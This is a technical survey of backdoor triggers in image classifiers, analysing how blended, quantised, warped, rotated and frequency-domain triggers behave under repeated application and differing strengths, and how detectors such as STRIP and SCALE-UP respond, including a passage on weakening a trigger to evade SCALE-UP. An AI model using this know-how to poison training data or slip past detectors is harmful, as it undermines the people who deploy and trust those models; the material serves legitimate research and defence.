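Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. It can change a blend only if the pattern itself goes outside the permitted range, because otherwise the result always lies between the original and the pattern. Truong and colleagues define their sine wave as 0.4 sin(0.05πj) in column j, which is negative in about half of the columns. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a black pixel at the lowest point of the wave becomes 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04, and clipping makes it 0. Every original value up to about 0.044 also becomes 0 there, so the 12 darkest levels on the 0 to 255 scale can't be told apart afterwards.

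A wrong estimate of the opacity causes a larger error than rounding. A defender who takes α to be 0.25 instead of 0.2 computes (130 − 62.5)/0.75 = 90, which is ten levels too dark. On real images, the defender must also estimate the pattern.

### Two different patterns

Suppose that blend A has opacity a and pattern p, and blend B has opacity b and pattern q. The two orders give

A, then B: (1 − a)(1 − b)x + a(1 − b)p + bq

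B, then A: (1 − a)(1 − b)x + b(1 − a)q + ap

The original image has the same weight in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ab(q − p), so the two blends commute only where their patterns agree or one of the opacities is zero. The later blend reduces the weight of the earlier pattern, while the later pattern keeps its full weight.

If the pixel is again 100, with a = 0.2 and p = 250 for A and b = 0.5 and q = 50 for B, applying A first gives 130, and B then gives 90. Applying B first gives 75, and A then gives 110. The difference between the final values, 90 − 110 = −20, equals 0.2 × 0.5 × (50 − 250). For two blends at 0.2, the difference is never more than about 10 levels, so the order of two faint blends is hard to see. With a = b = 1, the difference is q − p, because the later patch overwrites the earlier one where they overlap.

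Two blends in a row have the same effect as a single blend. In the example, applying A and then B is the same as blending once at an opacity of 0.6 with a pattern value of about 83. Someone who has only the finished picture can't tell whether it was blended once or several times.

A later blend never fully removes an earlier one. After B, a marked picture and its clean original still differ by (1 − b)a(p − x), the attacker's change multiplied by 1 − b. In the example, the 30 levels that A added shrink to 15. The covering rule therefore still requires an opaque cover, and if the pattern extends over the whole picture, that cover would erase all of it.

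## Quantisation, warping and added signals: triggers of other kinds

Comparing the patch with the blend can't isolate the effect of idempotence, because they also differ in size and visibility. Five other published attacks combine these properties differently. The success rates below come from experiments, while the effect of a second stamp and the reversibility of the first follow from the formulas. Brightness again runs from 0 to 255.

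### Rounding the colours

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, use a reduction in the number of brightness levels as their trigger. BppAttack normally keeps 32 of the usual 256 levels per colour (5 bits instead of 8), evenly spaced, and moves every value to the nearest one:

T(x) = 255 × round(31x/255) / 31

For a pixel value of 100, 31x/255 is 12.16, which rounds to 12. Scaling back gives 98.7, which is saved as 99. Applying the trigger again gives 12.04, which also rounds to 12, so the pixel stays at 99. The trigger is therefore idempotent, although it covers the whole picture. It isn't invertible, because all eight values from 95 to 102 become 99. No value changes by more than 4 levels, slightly less than the maximum change from the faintest cartoon that Chen and colleagues blended into faces.

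Rounding can turn a smooth sky into visible bands. To hide them, Wang and colleagues use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds one pixel at a time and passes each rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet reached. For example, if two adjacent pixels both have the value 102, the first rounds down to 98.7 and loses 3.3. Dithering adds 7/16 of that loss to the pixel on its right, which rises to 103.4 and rounds up to 106.9. A second pass changes nothing, because every pixel is already on a permitted level and there is no error to pass on, so dithering preserves idempotence.

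Saving the picture rounds 98.7 to 99, which introduces an error of 0.3 at that pixel when the image is quantised a second time. Plain rounding discards this error, but dithering passes it on to neighbouring pixels. In a large flat area of 99s, the errors accumulate until about 3.5% of the pixels change to 107.

*BppAttack* describes the standard dithering method in its text, but its pseudocode sets each neighbour to the current pixel's value plus a share of the error, which would smear the picture. The error also has the wrong sign. This is probably a misprint. The documentation page for BackdoorBench's *attack.Bpp* lists dithering as optional.

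BppAttack succeeded 99.79% to 99.99% of the time on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.88% to 94.54%. Wang and colleagues found that the attack still worked with 6 bits, where rounding alone moves a value by at most 2 levels, but weakened with 7 bits, where rounding moves it by at most 1. Their attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of attackers who can only poison a dataset.

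Because rounding is idempotent, a defender can test for this trigger by rounding the picture to 32 levels and checking whether it changes. A marked picture stays the same, while an ordinary photograph almost certainly changes. A blend has no equivalent test, because blending the pattern in a second time changes the picture again. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking colour depth could expose their attack. The test would fail if someone had compressed or resized the picture after marking it, though that might also disable the trigger.

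A defender might instead try to overwrite the mark by rounding every picture more coarsely, to 16 levels. This doesn't satisfy the covering rule, because the rounding boundaries of the two scales don't line up. A clean pixel of 94 rounds to 102 on the 16-level scale, but BppAttack first moves it to 90, which then rounds to 85. The results differ in this way for 32 of the 256 possible pixel values, so part of the mark remains.

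### Adding a wave

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a fixed signal v to the picture, so T(x) = x + v. Later papers call the attack SIG. For traffic signs, the signal in column j of a picture m pixels wide is

v = 20 sin(2π × 6j/m),

which makes six faint vertical waves across the picture.

Stamping an image twice gives x + 2v, which doubles the height of the wave. At a crest, a pixel of 100 goes to 120, then 140, and reaches the limit of 255 at the eighth stamp. Adding the wave doesn't fade the original as blending does, so a defender who knows v can subtract it. This fails where clipping has occurred, because a single stamp turns every value from 235 to 255 into 255 at a crest. After a few dozen stamps, every column in which the wave isn't zero is entirely black or white, and further stamps change nothing.

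SIG is a clean-label attack, so it needs many marked pictures. For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that gradually brightens the picture from left to right. When they marked 40% of the target digit's training images and used the same ramp in training and at test time, the attack succeeded 69% to 91% of the time across four target digits. Traffic signs were harder to attack. When they marked 20% of the target class, the weakest wave they tested succeeded 26% to 73% of the time, depending on the target, and these averages cover only the seven classes easiest to attack.

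Doubling the signal's strength has the same effect as stamping it a second time. With 7 as the target digit and 30% of its images marked, doubling the ramp's strength raised the success rate from 49% to 77%.

### Moving the pixels

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, leave the colours alone and bend the picture slightly. They give each point of a 4×4 grid a small random displacement and interpolate a smooth field M between the points, which they then use for every picture. The marked picture takes the colour at position u from a nearby position in the original:

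T(x)(u) = x(u + M(u))

Applying this twice gives

T(T(x))(u) = x(u + M(u) + M(u + M(u))).

M changes slowly across the picture, so the last term is close to M(u) and the second warp roughly doubles the displacement. WaNet is therefore not idempotent, except on pictures such as a plain white square, where moving the pixels has no effect.

The displacement at the grid points averages only half a pixel along each axis, so most positions fall between pixels and the software has to average the nearest ones. This blurs the picture, as a row of five pixels moved half a pixel to the left shows:

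| | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved once | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved twice | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved one whole pixel | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two half-pixel moves put the bright spot in the right place but spread it over three pixels. A defender who knows M can move everything approximately back into place but can't fully restore the detail.

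WaNet's success rate was 99.55% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.78% on the other three datasets. Nguyen and Tran also showed 50 marked pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack worked on 96% of them. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran WaNet at a 5% poisoning rate, and its success rate was 96.81% on CIFAR-10 but only 67.66% on traffic signs.

Xu and colleagues' own attack rotates the picture by 16° anticlockwise or shifts it 6 pixels to the right. Applying the rotation twice turns the picture by 32°, and applying it 45 times makes two full turns, which leaves the picture upright but blurred and without its corners. Rotating the picture 16° clockwise undoes a single application, except for the blur and whatever left the frame. Shifting by whole pixels causes no blur, but each shift pushes six columns out of the picture, so nothing of a 32-pixel-wide original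 remains after six shifts.

Both versions of BATT had success rates above 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The rate fell substantially when the angle or shift differed from the one used in training, although nearby values sometimes worked. Applying the rotation or shift twice might therefore stop the trigger from working, whereas applying SIG or a blend twice makes the trigger stronger. In a test with photographs of real traffic signs, the model gave the target label to every picture at the chosen angle, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many photographs they took.

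### Blending frequencies instead of pixels

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, blend the amplitudes of the slowest waves, about 4% of the total, with those of a trigger picture. All the phases stay as they were. For each of those waves, with amplitude A in the original and B in the trigger picture, the new amplitude is

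(1 − α)A + αB.

This is the blend formula with amplitudes in place of pixels. At FIBA's usual setting for skin photographs, α = 0.15, an amplitude of 1,000 blended with a trigger amplitude of 3,000 becomes 1,300 after one stamp and 1,555 after two, for an effective opacity of 0.2775 after the second. Someone who knows α and B can recover the original as (1,300 − 450)/0.85 = 1,000, up to errors from rounding and clipping the pixels. With α = 1, FIBA would overwrite those amplitudes and so be idempotent, like a patch applied to frequencies.

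FIBA changes almost every pixel but adds no fixed pattern. Each altered wave keeps its original phase, so the same trigger picture produces different pixel changes in different pictures.

On ISIC-2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic categories, FIBA had a success rate of 99.53% with 10% of the training images poisoned. Clean accuracy was 85.43%, compared with 86.15% for an unpoisoned network. An opaque patch and an ordinary blend had slightly higher success rates, 99.85% and 99.92%, so FIBA's advantage is that it is harder to see.

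### What the network learns from near misses

A network can learn a broader rule than the attacker intended. Feng and colleagues trained FIBA's network on additional images that were blended with other pictures and correctly labelled. Without this step, the network also gave the target label to 83.05% of images when they used other trigger pictures; with it, the rate fell to 7.21%. Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained in the ordinary way relied on pixel artefacts instead of the warp, so they added correctly labelled images with randomly disturbed warps. BATT similarly rotates the remaining training images by random angles of up to 10° and keeps their labels.

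These extra images make it harder to predict how a network will respond to a second stamp. A double warp or a 32° rotation differs from the trigger used in training, so the network might treat it as another near miss. BppAttack creates little of this uncertainty because a second stamp barely changes the picture.

### Which triggers people notice

Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 photographs of traffic signs with marked copies, explained the attack to 40 people, and asked them which pictures were genuine. Wang and colleagues repeated the test and added BppAttack. The table gives the share of wrong answers, where 50% is guessing:

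| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blend | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| SIG | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| WaNet | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | – | 49.4% |

The two studies agree closely. Barni and colleagues had described their wave on traffic signs as almost invisible, but people who knew what to look for spotted it more reliably than the patch, and could only guess when shown BppAttack images.

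### The families compared

An idempotent trigger can thus be large and practically invisible. A trigger can also be small without being idempotent, as with the faint patch in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*. Idempotence has no obvious connection with attack success, since BppAttack and WaNet both have success rates above 99% on CIFAR-10. Idempotence alone doesn't make a trigger easy to find, since BppAttack evaded Neural Cleanse, a scanner that searches a trained network for small patches, in Wang and colleagues' tests.

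A more direct experiment would compare BppAttack with a fixed pattern that adds or subtracts up to 4 levels across the whole picture. Both triggers would be large and faint, but only BppAttack would be idempotent. Even this comparison would not isolate idempotence completely, because BppAttack's changes also depend on the picture.

In the table below, the columns on idempotence, invertibility and area follow from the definitions, not from experiments. The last column uses the two studies of human viewers where they tested the trigger. For the other triggers, it relies on the papers' descriptions or on the size of the change. "Invertible" assumes that the defender knows the trigger exactly.

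| Trigger | Idempotent | Invertible | Area | Visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque patch | Yes | No | Local | Yes |
| Faint patch | No | Yes, up to rounding | Local | Less than an opaque one |
| Full-picture blend | No | Yes, up to rounding | Global | Yes, at usual opacities |
| BppAttack | Yes, apart from small dithering effects | No | Global | Hardly |
| SIG | No, until pixels clip | Yes, where pixels haven't clipped | Global | Yes |
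| WaNet | No | Approximately; loses fine detail | Global | Sometimes |
| BATT, rotation | No | Approximately; loses corners and fine detail | Global | Yes, but looks natural |
| BATT, shift | No | Except for the columns that leave the frame | Global | Yes, but looks natural |
| FIBA | No | Yes, up to rounding and clipping | Global in pixels, local in frequencies | Hardly |

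## Triggers stronger or weaker at use than in training

Blending a pattern in twice only raises its opacity, so the closest evidence on how a trained network responds to a second stamp comes from experiments that change a trigger's strength between training and use. Lin and colleagues ran the largest set, testing seven attacks at many strengths, and present it as the first systematic study of the question. But Chen and colleagues had already used different opacities in training and at use in 2017, and Shokri Kalisa (2023) had questioned the need for equal strengths in a thesis on federated learning, where several parties train one model without sharing their data.

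### One network for each training strength

The seven attacks are BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet, BppAttack, and two that use JPEG compression and photo filters as triggers. "Strength" means opacity for a blend, opacity or width for a patch, height for the SIG wave, and displacement for WaNet. Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images (10% for a set of faces), trained a separate network at each strength, and tested each network at every strength.

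Their most detailed results are for handwritten digits with a white 3×3 square in the corner. These are some of the success rates:

| Opacity in training | Used at 0.1 | Used at 0.2 | Used at 0.35 | Used at 0.5 | Used at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% | 24.7% | 35.5% |
| 0.2 | 63.6% | 93.5% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 43.5% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
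| 1 | 9.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% | 76.8% | 99.9% |

These rates include images of the target class, so a rate near 10% means that the backdoor doesn't work.

Stamping the trigger twice at opacity 0.2 gives an effective opacity of 0.36. For the network trained at 0.2, the success rate rises from 93.5% at opacity 0.2 to 96.8% at 0.35 and 97.2% at 0.4. A second stamp would therefore help the attacker only a little, since the success rate is already high.

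A network trained on the square at 0.2 opacity also responds to an opaque one, but a network trained on the opaque square does not respond to it at 0.2. Lin and colleagues describe the first effect as generalisation and the second as overfitting to the strong trigger. A network trained at 0.1 barely learns the backdoor, and making the square opaque at use raises the success rate only to 35.5%.

The activations of the neurons most involved in the backdoor may explain this. A stronger trigger at use moved these activations further from their values on clean images. Training on a stronger trigger instead made marked and clean images harder to tell apart by these activations.

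### What a second stamp would do

The same grids exist for triggers that get stronger each time they are applied. In the next table, the higher strength is the one Lin and colleagues tested that comes closest to applying the trigger twice. For SIG, it matches two applications exactly, except where pixel values are clipped.

| Trigger | Lower and higher strength | Lower in training and use | Lower in training, higher in use | Higher in training, lower in use |
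| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square patch, digits | 0.2 and 0.35 | 93.5% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Hello Kitty blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 46.07% | 82.24% | 20.85% |
| Hello Kitty blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 89.85% | 99.80% | 21.13% |
| SIG wave, CIFAR-10 | 10 and 20 | 66.28% | 96.51% | 19.77% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 and 2 | 95.50% | 99.95% | 65.25% |
| WaNet, faces | 0.6 and 1.2 | 90.43% | 55.34% | 55.56% |

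Applying a trigger twice at use helps most when the trigger is barely strong enough. With the cartoon blended at 0.05, the second application raises the share of images on which the trigger works from about half to four in five.

The last column shows what happens when someone strengthens the marked training images with an extra stamp of the trigger, but the attacker still applies it only once at use. With the cartoon at 0.1, the attack would mostly fail, so it matters whether the extra stamp is on the training data or on the pictures the finished model receives. It makes little difference with the faint square on digits, because a network trained with the square at 0.35 still responds to it at 0.2 in 93.5% of cases.

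WaNet on faces is the exception. Doubling the warp cut the success rate from 90.43% to 55.34%, but increasing it to more than three times its training strength brought the rate back to 88.57%. Lin and colleagues attribute such swings to the periodic way the distortion changes. These tests don't include the extra blur that a real second warp would add.

The table leaves out the opaque patch and BppAttack because a second stamp doesn't strengthen them. Using fewer colour levels does strengthen BppAttack, because it changes the image more. Lin and colleagues ran this attack by poisoning data alone, without the control over training that its inventors assumed. On CIFAR-10, the usual 5-bit version succeeded 10.84% of the time, no better than chance, while a much coarser 3-bit version reached 85.77%. On faces, the 5-bit version still reached 86.95%. The success rates above 99% in the original experiments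 therefore depended partly on the attacker's control over training, at least on CIFAR-10.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the opacity of the blend from 0.01 to 0.4 and the height of the SIG wave from 5 to 40. Above a threshold, a network trained on one strength also responded to stronger versions but was less likely to respond to weaker ones. The threshold for the blend was an opacity of about 0.05 at a 5% poisoning rate. A mismatch in strength had less effect when more of the training images carried the trigger.

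They also moved the BadNets patch, which has no strength to vary if it stays opaque. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in one top corner also worked with the patch in the other top corner, but not in the bottom corners. This is surprising because Li and colleagues had found that a shift of two or three pixels could halve the success rate. Random left–right flipping during training would explain the result, because the network would see the patch on both sides. But the result did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so flipping can't be the whole explanation.

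### When a stronger trigger works worse

The rule fails more often when "stronger" means larger. Lin and colleagues trained a network on the face images with a picture of a flower 8 pixels wide as the trigger. The trigger worked on 99.84% of images at that width but on only 29.10% at 24 pixels, which is close to the rate for a failed attack on this dataset. They suggest that the two flowers overlap too little for a network trained on the small one to recognise the large one. This failure has no bearing on idempotence, because stamping a patch again never enlarges it, but it matters for a sticker photographed from different distances.

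Network architecture also affects how well a trigger works at an opacity other than the one used in training. After training on a patch at opacity 0.2, EfficientNet B0, a compact image classifier, responded to 99.28% of images with the patch at that opacity, 100% at 0.4, and 62.04% when the patch was opaque. Each extra stamp of the 0.2 patch makes it more opaque, so a dozen stamps might weaken the response, though two would not. SimpleViT, which processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles, was trained on the opaque patch and still responded to 70.24% of images with the patch at 0.2, compared with about 11% for ResNet-18, the network used in most of the other experiments.

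Lin and colleagues also tried physical triggers on networks they had trained with digital ones. They used stickers of different sizes for the patch and translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities for the blend. Attacks succeeded when the physical trigger was stronger than the one in training and failed when it was weaker. Success rates were generally lower than in the digital tests. Stacking two of the plastic sheets would be a physical version of blending twice.

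### Two strengths in one training set

An attacker who doesn't know how strong the trigger will be when it is used can include triggers of several strengths in the training data. Lin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the square patch, at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Half of the poisoned images had the patch at opacity 0.1 and the other half at a higher opacity. They recorded each network's lowest success rate across ten test opacities from 0.1 to 1.

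The best of these worst cases was 10.61% with a single training opacity and 92.77% with a mixture. In the paper's abstract, the 92.77% is for a mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but in the detailed results it is for 0.7 and 0.1, and the mixture of 1.0 and 0.1 reached 66.98%. The 10.61% figure excludes training opacities below 0.4. A single opacity of 0.2 had a worst case of 16.16%, which hardly changes the comparison.

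A network trained only on faint copies of the patch, at 0.1, responded to the patch at 0.1 in 11.64% of cases, again no better than chance. Adding strong copies to the training data made the same faint patch effective. Perhaps the network first learns to recognize the patch from the strong copies and then learns to detect it in the faint ones.

Blending a trigger of opacity 0.1 once into some training images and twice into others also produces a mixture of two strengths, 0.1 and 0.19. The nearest mixture that Lin and colleagues tested, 0.1 and 0.2, was the one that failed. Its success rate was 14.53% at opacity 0.1 and 40.13% with the opaque patch, whereas training at 0.2 alone gave 97.22% with the opaque patch. Blending the trigger a second time into half of the poisoned images would therefore probably not bring the benefit of mixing strengths, at least for a trigger this faint.

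### How large a trigger has to be

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat the trigger as a fixed vector η that the attacker adds to the input both in training and in use. Their theory therefore covers triggers that are larger or smaller at both stages, but not triggers whose strength differs between the two. By their definition, an attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and marked inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors would.

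The attack is hindered when marked inputs overlap with clean inputs of another class, because the model is then trained on conflicting labels for similar inputs. A longer η reduces this conflict by moving the marked inputs further from the clean ones. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which clean data become sparse fastest.

For two classes of normally distributed data and n training examples, that is the direction in which the data vary least. There are then two constants, c₁ < c₂, such that the attack

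succeeds if ‖η‖² ≥ c₂ ln n and fails if ‖η‖² ≤ c₁ ln n.

The required trigger length therefore grows roughly with √(ln n), so going from a thousand examples to a million raises it by only about 41%. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds. One such case is the corner of MNIST images, which is dark in every clean image.

In a simulation with two clouds of points, triggers along the direction of least variance, at right angles to the line between the clouds, caused the fewest errors on marked inputs. Image classifiers may behave differently. The pattern that Truong and colleagues built from directions of least variance never worked on much more than half of the images.

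Of the main triggers, only SIG adds the same values to every image. A patch with pixel values p changes an image x by p − x, and a blend with opacity α changes it by α(p − x), so both changes depend on the image. The theory assumes a fixed addition, so it describes an opaque patch only where the pixels underneath are the same in every image.

This affects how to read the paper's own test. Wang, Xian and colleagues put square patches of different brightness on digits and on CIFAR-10 images and took the brightness as the trigger's size:

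| Brightness of the patch (0 to 255) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, digits | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Success rate, CIFAR-10 | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

The corner of a digit image is dark, so a brighter patch changes it more, and the first row supports the theory. On CIFAR-10 the patch replaces pixels of every brightness, and a brighter patch can change a bright pixel less. For example, a patch of brightness 1 changes a pixel of 120 by 119, while a patch of brightness 30 changes it by 90. The success rate rises in the second row too, but on bright pictures the size of the change can't be the reason.

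### Choosing the label by strength

A trigger with adjustable strength could have several target labels instead of one. For example, the same pattern could make the model predict "cat" at opacity 0.2 and "ship" at opacity 0.5. Xue and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack of this kind, called One-to-N.

A network trained only on the faint pattern also responds to stronger ones, as Lin and colleagues measured, so it would label both "cat". To get a different label for the stronger pattern, the attacker must include it in the training set with that label, and the network must learn to judge how strong the pattern is. This requires combining evidence from many pixels, because a single pixel can have the same value at different opacities. Under a white pattern, for example, an original brightness of 0.5 at opacity 0.2 gives 0.6, and so does 0.375 at opacity 0.36.

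The blend formula implies that a second stamp can change the label. Suppose opacities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 correspond to three targets. Stamping an image twice at 0.3 gives an effective opacity of 0.51, very close to the third target's 0.5. Stamping twice at 0.1 gives 0.19, about halfway between the first and second targets, so the result is hard to predict. The attacker can choose opacities that avoid such overlaps, but each extra target leaves less space between the opacities.

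### Patterns that carry bits

An opaque patch has no strength to vary, but the attacker can change its colours. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) used colour changes to let an attacker choose any of 1,000 labels when using the backdoor. They worked with ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Each class has a 30-bit code. To find the codes, Schneider and colleagues ran sample images through a publicly available classifier and reduced its internal representation to the 30 directions that best separate the classes. A bit is 1 if the average image of the class lies above the centre of all the classes in that direction, and 0 otherwise. Similar classes share many bits, so what the network learns from one class's trigger helps it recognise another's.

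They wrote the same codes into images in two ways. The patch is a black-and-white grid in the top left corner, with an 8×8 square for each bit, and covers 3.8% of the picture. For the blend, they divided the whole picture into 30 rectangles, gave each one of two colours according to its bit, and mixed the result in at opacity 0.2. For comparison, they repeated both attacks with a random pattern for each class. The success rates are averages over all 1,000 targets:

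| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Patch, feature codes | Blend, feature codes | Patch, random patterns | Blend, random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 74.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 0.1% |

With two poisoned images per class, the patch works most of the time and the blend never works. With eight per class, the difference almost disappears if the codes follow the features. If the patterns are random, the network learns the patch perfectly but doesn't learn the blend at all. The comparison holds the number of bits and poisoned images constant, but not size or visibility, so the blend's slower start can't be attributed to idempotence.

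The patch stays below 96% because some classes share a code. Thirty bits could distinguish about a billion classes, but codes that depend on the features aren't evenly distributed.

In another experiment with the patch, Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned image in each of 100 classes. As they added poisoned images to the other 900 classes, the patch's success rate on the first 100 rose from almost nothing to over 70%. Checking only the training images of the most important classes would therefore not protect them. Four standard methods for removing backdoors, each using 1% of the clean data, lowered the patch's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Removing the backdoor completely took further training on about 40% of the clean data.

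When patches overwrite pixels, a second patch in the same place covers the first completely, so the last code always decides the label. Blending in a second code keeps both. If the two colours are black (0) and white (1), one blend at 0.2 makes a white rectangle 0.2 brighter than a black one would be over the same background. Blending in the same code again raises this contrast to 0.36. If the second code is different, then wherever the two codes disagree, an original background value x becomes 0.64x + 0.2 if the second bit is white and 0.64x + 0.16 if it is black. The contrast there is only 0.04, so the network may well detect neither code.

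## STRIP, SCALE-UP and a variance test: detecting marked images

A trigger has to work on many different pictures, so a marked image often keeps its target label when someone alters the rest of it. An ordinary picture of a ship is more likely to lose the label "ship". Several detectors look for this difference. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so these detectors don't apply it, and idempotence doesn't directly affect them. But they change how strongly the trigger shows, and the result depends on the trigger's opacity.

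### STRIP: mixing in clean pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image that reaches a finished model. The defender needs a small set of clean pictures and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. STRIP mixes the suspect image with many clean pictures separately and runs the mixtures through the model. It then computes the entropy of the predictions, which is 0 when all the probability is on one label and about 3.3 bits when it is spread evenly over ten. STRIP flags the image if the entropy is below a threshold.

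Gao and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, 600 of which had a square in the bottom right corner and the label 7. When they mixed a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied. With the square on the 8, the network labelled all four mixtures as 7. Across several datasets and triggers, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of marked ones.

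The trigger formula gives the strength of the trigger in such a mixture. If the suspect image has weight w and the clean picture is c, the mixture is

wT(x) + (1 − w)c = w(1 − a)x + wap + (1 − w)c.

Mixing a marked image at weight w with another image reduces the pattern's opacity from a to wa. In an equal mix, the opacity of an opaque patch falls from 1 to 0.5, and that of a blended pattern falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

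In Lin and colleagues' tests of mismatched trigger strengths, halving the opacity reduced the effect of the opaque square much less than that of the blended cartoon. STRIP, which mixes each input with other images, should therefore miss many blended triggers. However, a mixture of two pictures shows no clear object, so a faint pattern can influence the classification more easily than it would in an ordinary picture.

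The result also depends on the weights STRIP uses to mix pictures. Its mixing function, the standard addWeighted, doesn't require the two weights to add up to 1. If both are 1, a white patch stays fully white because the sum is clipped at the maximum brightness, but a black patch adds nothing, so only the clean picture shows there. A pattern blended in at 0.2 keeps its full contrast wherever the sum stays below the maximum.

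STRIP assumes that the trigger leads to the same label on every picture. The next-digit-up attack from *BadNets* breaks this assumption because its label depends on the digit, which the mixing obscures. STRIP also performs poorly against WaNet. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports STRIP's AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random marked image above a random clean one. It was 0.989 for BadNets but 0.475 for WaNet, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This may be because the clean picture in the mixture isn't warped, and WaNet trains the network to ignore imperfect warps.

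### SCALE-UP: multiplying the brightness

SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, so it works on a model that someone else runs as an online service. It makes five copies of the input image, multiplies their pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 respectively, and clips the results at the maximum brightness. The score is the fraction of these copies that get the same label as the original. The defender flags the image as suspicious if its score is above a chosen threshold.

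Guo, Li and colleagues found that clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels under scaling more often than clean images from others. A defender who has a few clean images of each class can correct for this using the average and spread of each class's scores.

The SCALE-UP paper also proves that a scaled marked image always keeps the target label if the network is treated as kernel regression, a simpler kind of model, and the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far less of the data, so the theorem may explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it.

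Multiplying a marked image by n gives

nT(x) = n(1 − a)x + nap.

Multiplying by n scales the pattern and the picture equally, so their ratio stays the same until pixels clip. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, pixels above 1/3 become white at n = 3, and those above 1/11 at n = 11.

An opaque patch made only of black and white pixels survives scaling exactly, because white pixels are already at the maximum value and multiplying zero leaves black pixels unchanged. However, the picture around the patch turns white, so a plain white patch can disappear into the background, while a black one stands out more.

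A blend loses its pattern as the pixels clip. Take an original brightness of 0.2 and a pattern with black and white parts at an opacity of 0.2:

| Scale | Under a white part | Under a black part | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Scaling by 3 makes the pattern clearer here, and scaling by 7 erases it. A smaller factor erases it on a brighter background. At n = 3, the pattern has no contrast left where the original brightness is above about 0.42.

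Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, saw the same thing in real images. In one CIFAR-10 example, the blended trigger had almost vanished at a scale of 7. They found that blended images had scores indistinguishable from those of clean images, while BadNets images had scores that differed on average but varied widely. Some clean images also score highly, because a dark object keeps its shape when everything around it turns white.

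The MSPC detector subtracts a small amount from every pixel before scaling, which delays clipping. It also learns a mask that hides most of the picture and keeps the parts where the trigger takes effect. Unlike SCALE-UP, it doesn't need the user to choose a threshold.

*RPP* compares these detectors on CIFAR-10, using them to find poisoned training images:

| Detector | BadNets images found | False alarms | Blended images found | False alarms |
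| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | 98.5% | 10.3% | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0% | 19.3% | 77.1% | 20.1% |
| MSPC | 92.2% | 22.7% | 94.8% | 12.4% |

STRIP and SCALE-UP do worse on the blend, as expected from the formula, but they still find most of the blended images. *RPP* uses a chessboard pattern for BadNets and describes it as added to the picture, so it may not be an opaque patch, and the comparison is not strictly between a patch and a blend.

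### Weakening the trigger to evade SCALE-UP

An attacker can evade SCALE-UP by using a weaker trigger than the one in the training data. Lin and colleagues trained a network on a trigger at strength 1.0. When they attacked it with the trigger at the same strength, SCALE-UP had an AUC of 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99.65% of the time. At strength 0.7, the attack still succeeded 91.62% of the time, but the AUC fell to 0.62, only somewhat better than guessing.

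Clipping could explain this if the strength is an opacity and the patch has dark parts. An opaque black square stays black at every scale. At an opacity of 0.7 over a background brightness of 0.5, the square has a brightness of 0.15, and multiplying by 7 turns it white. The white parts of the patch are also white at that scale, so the patch loses its pattern.

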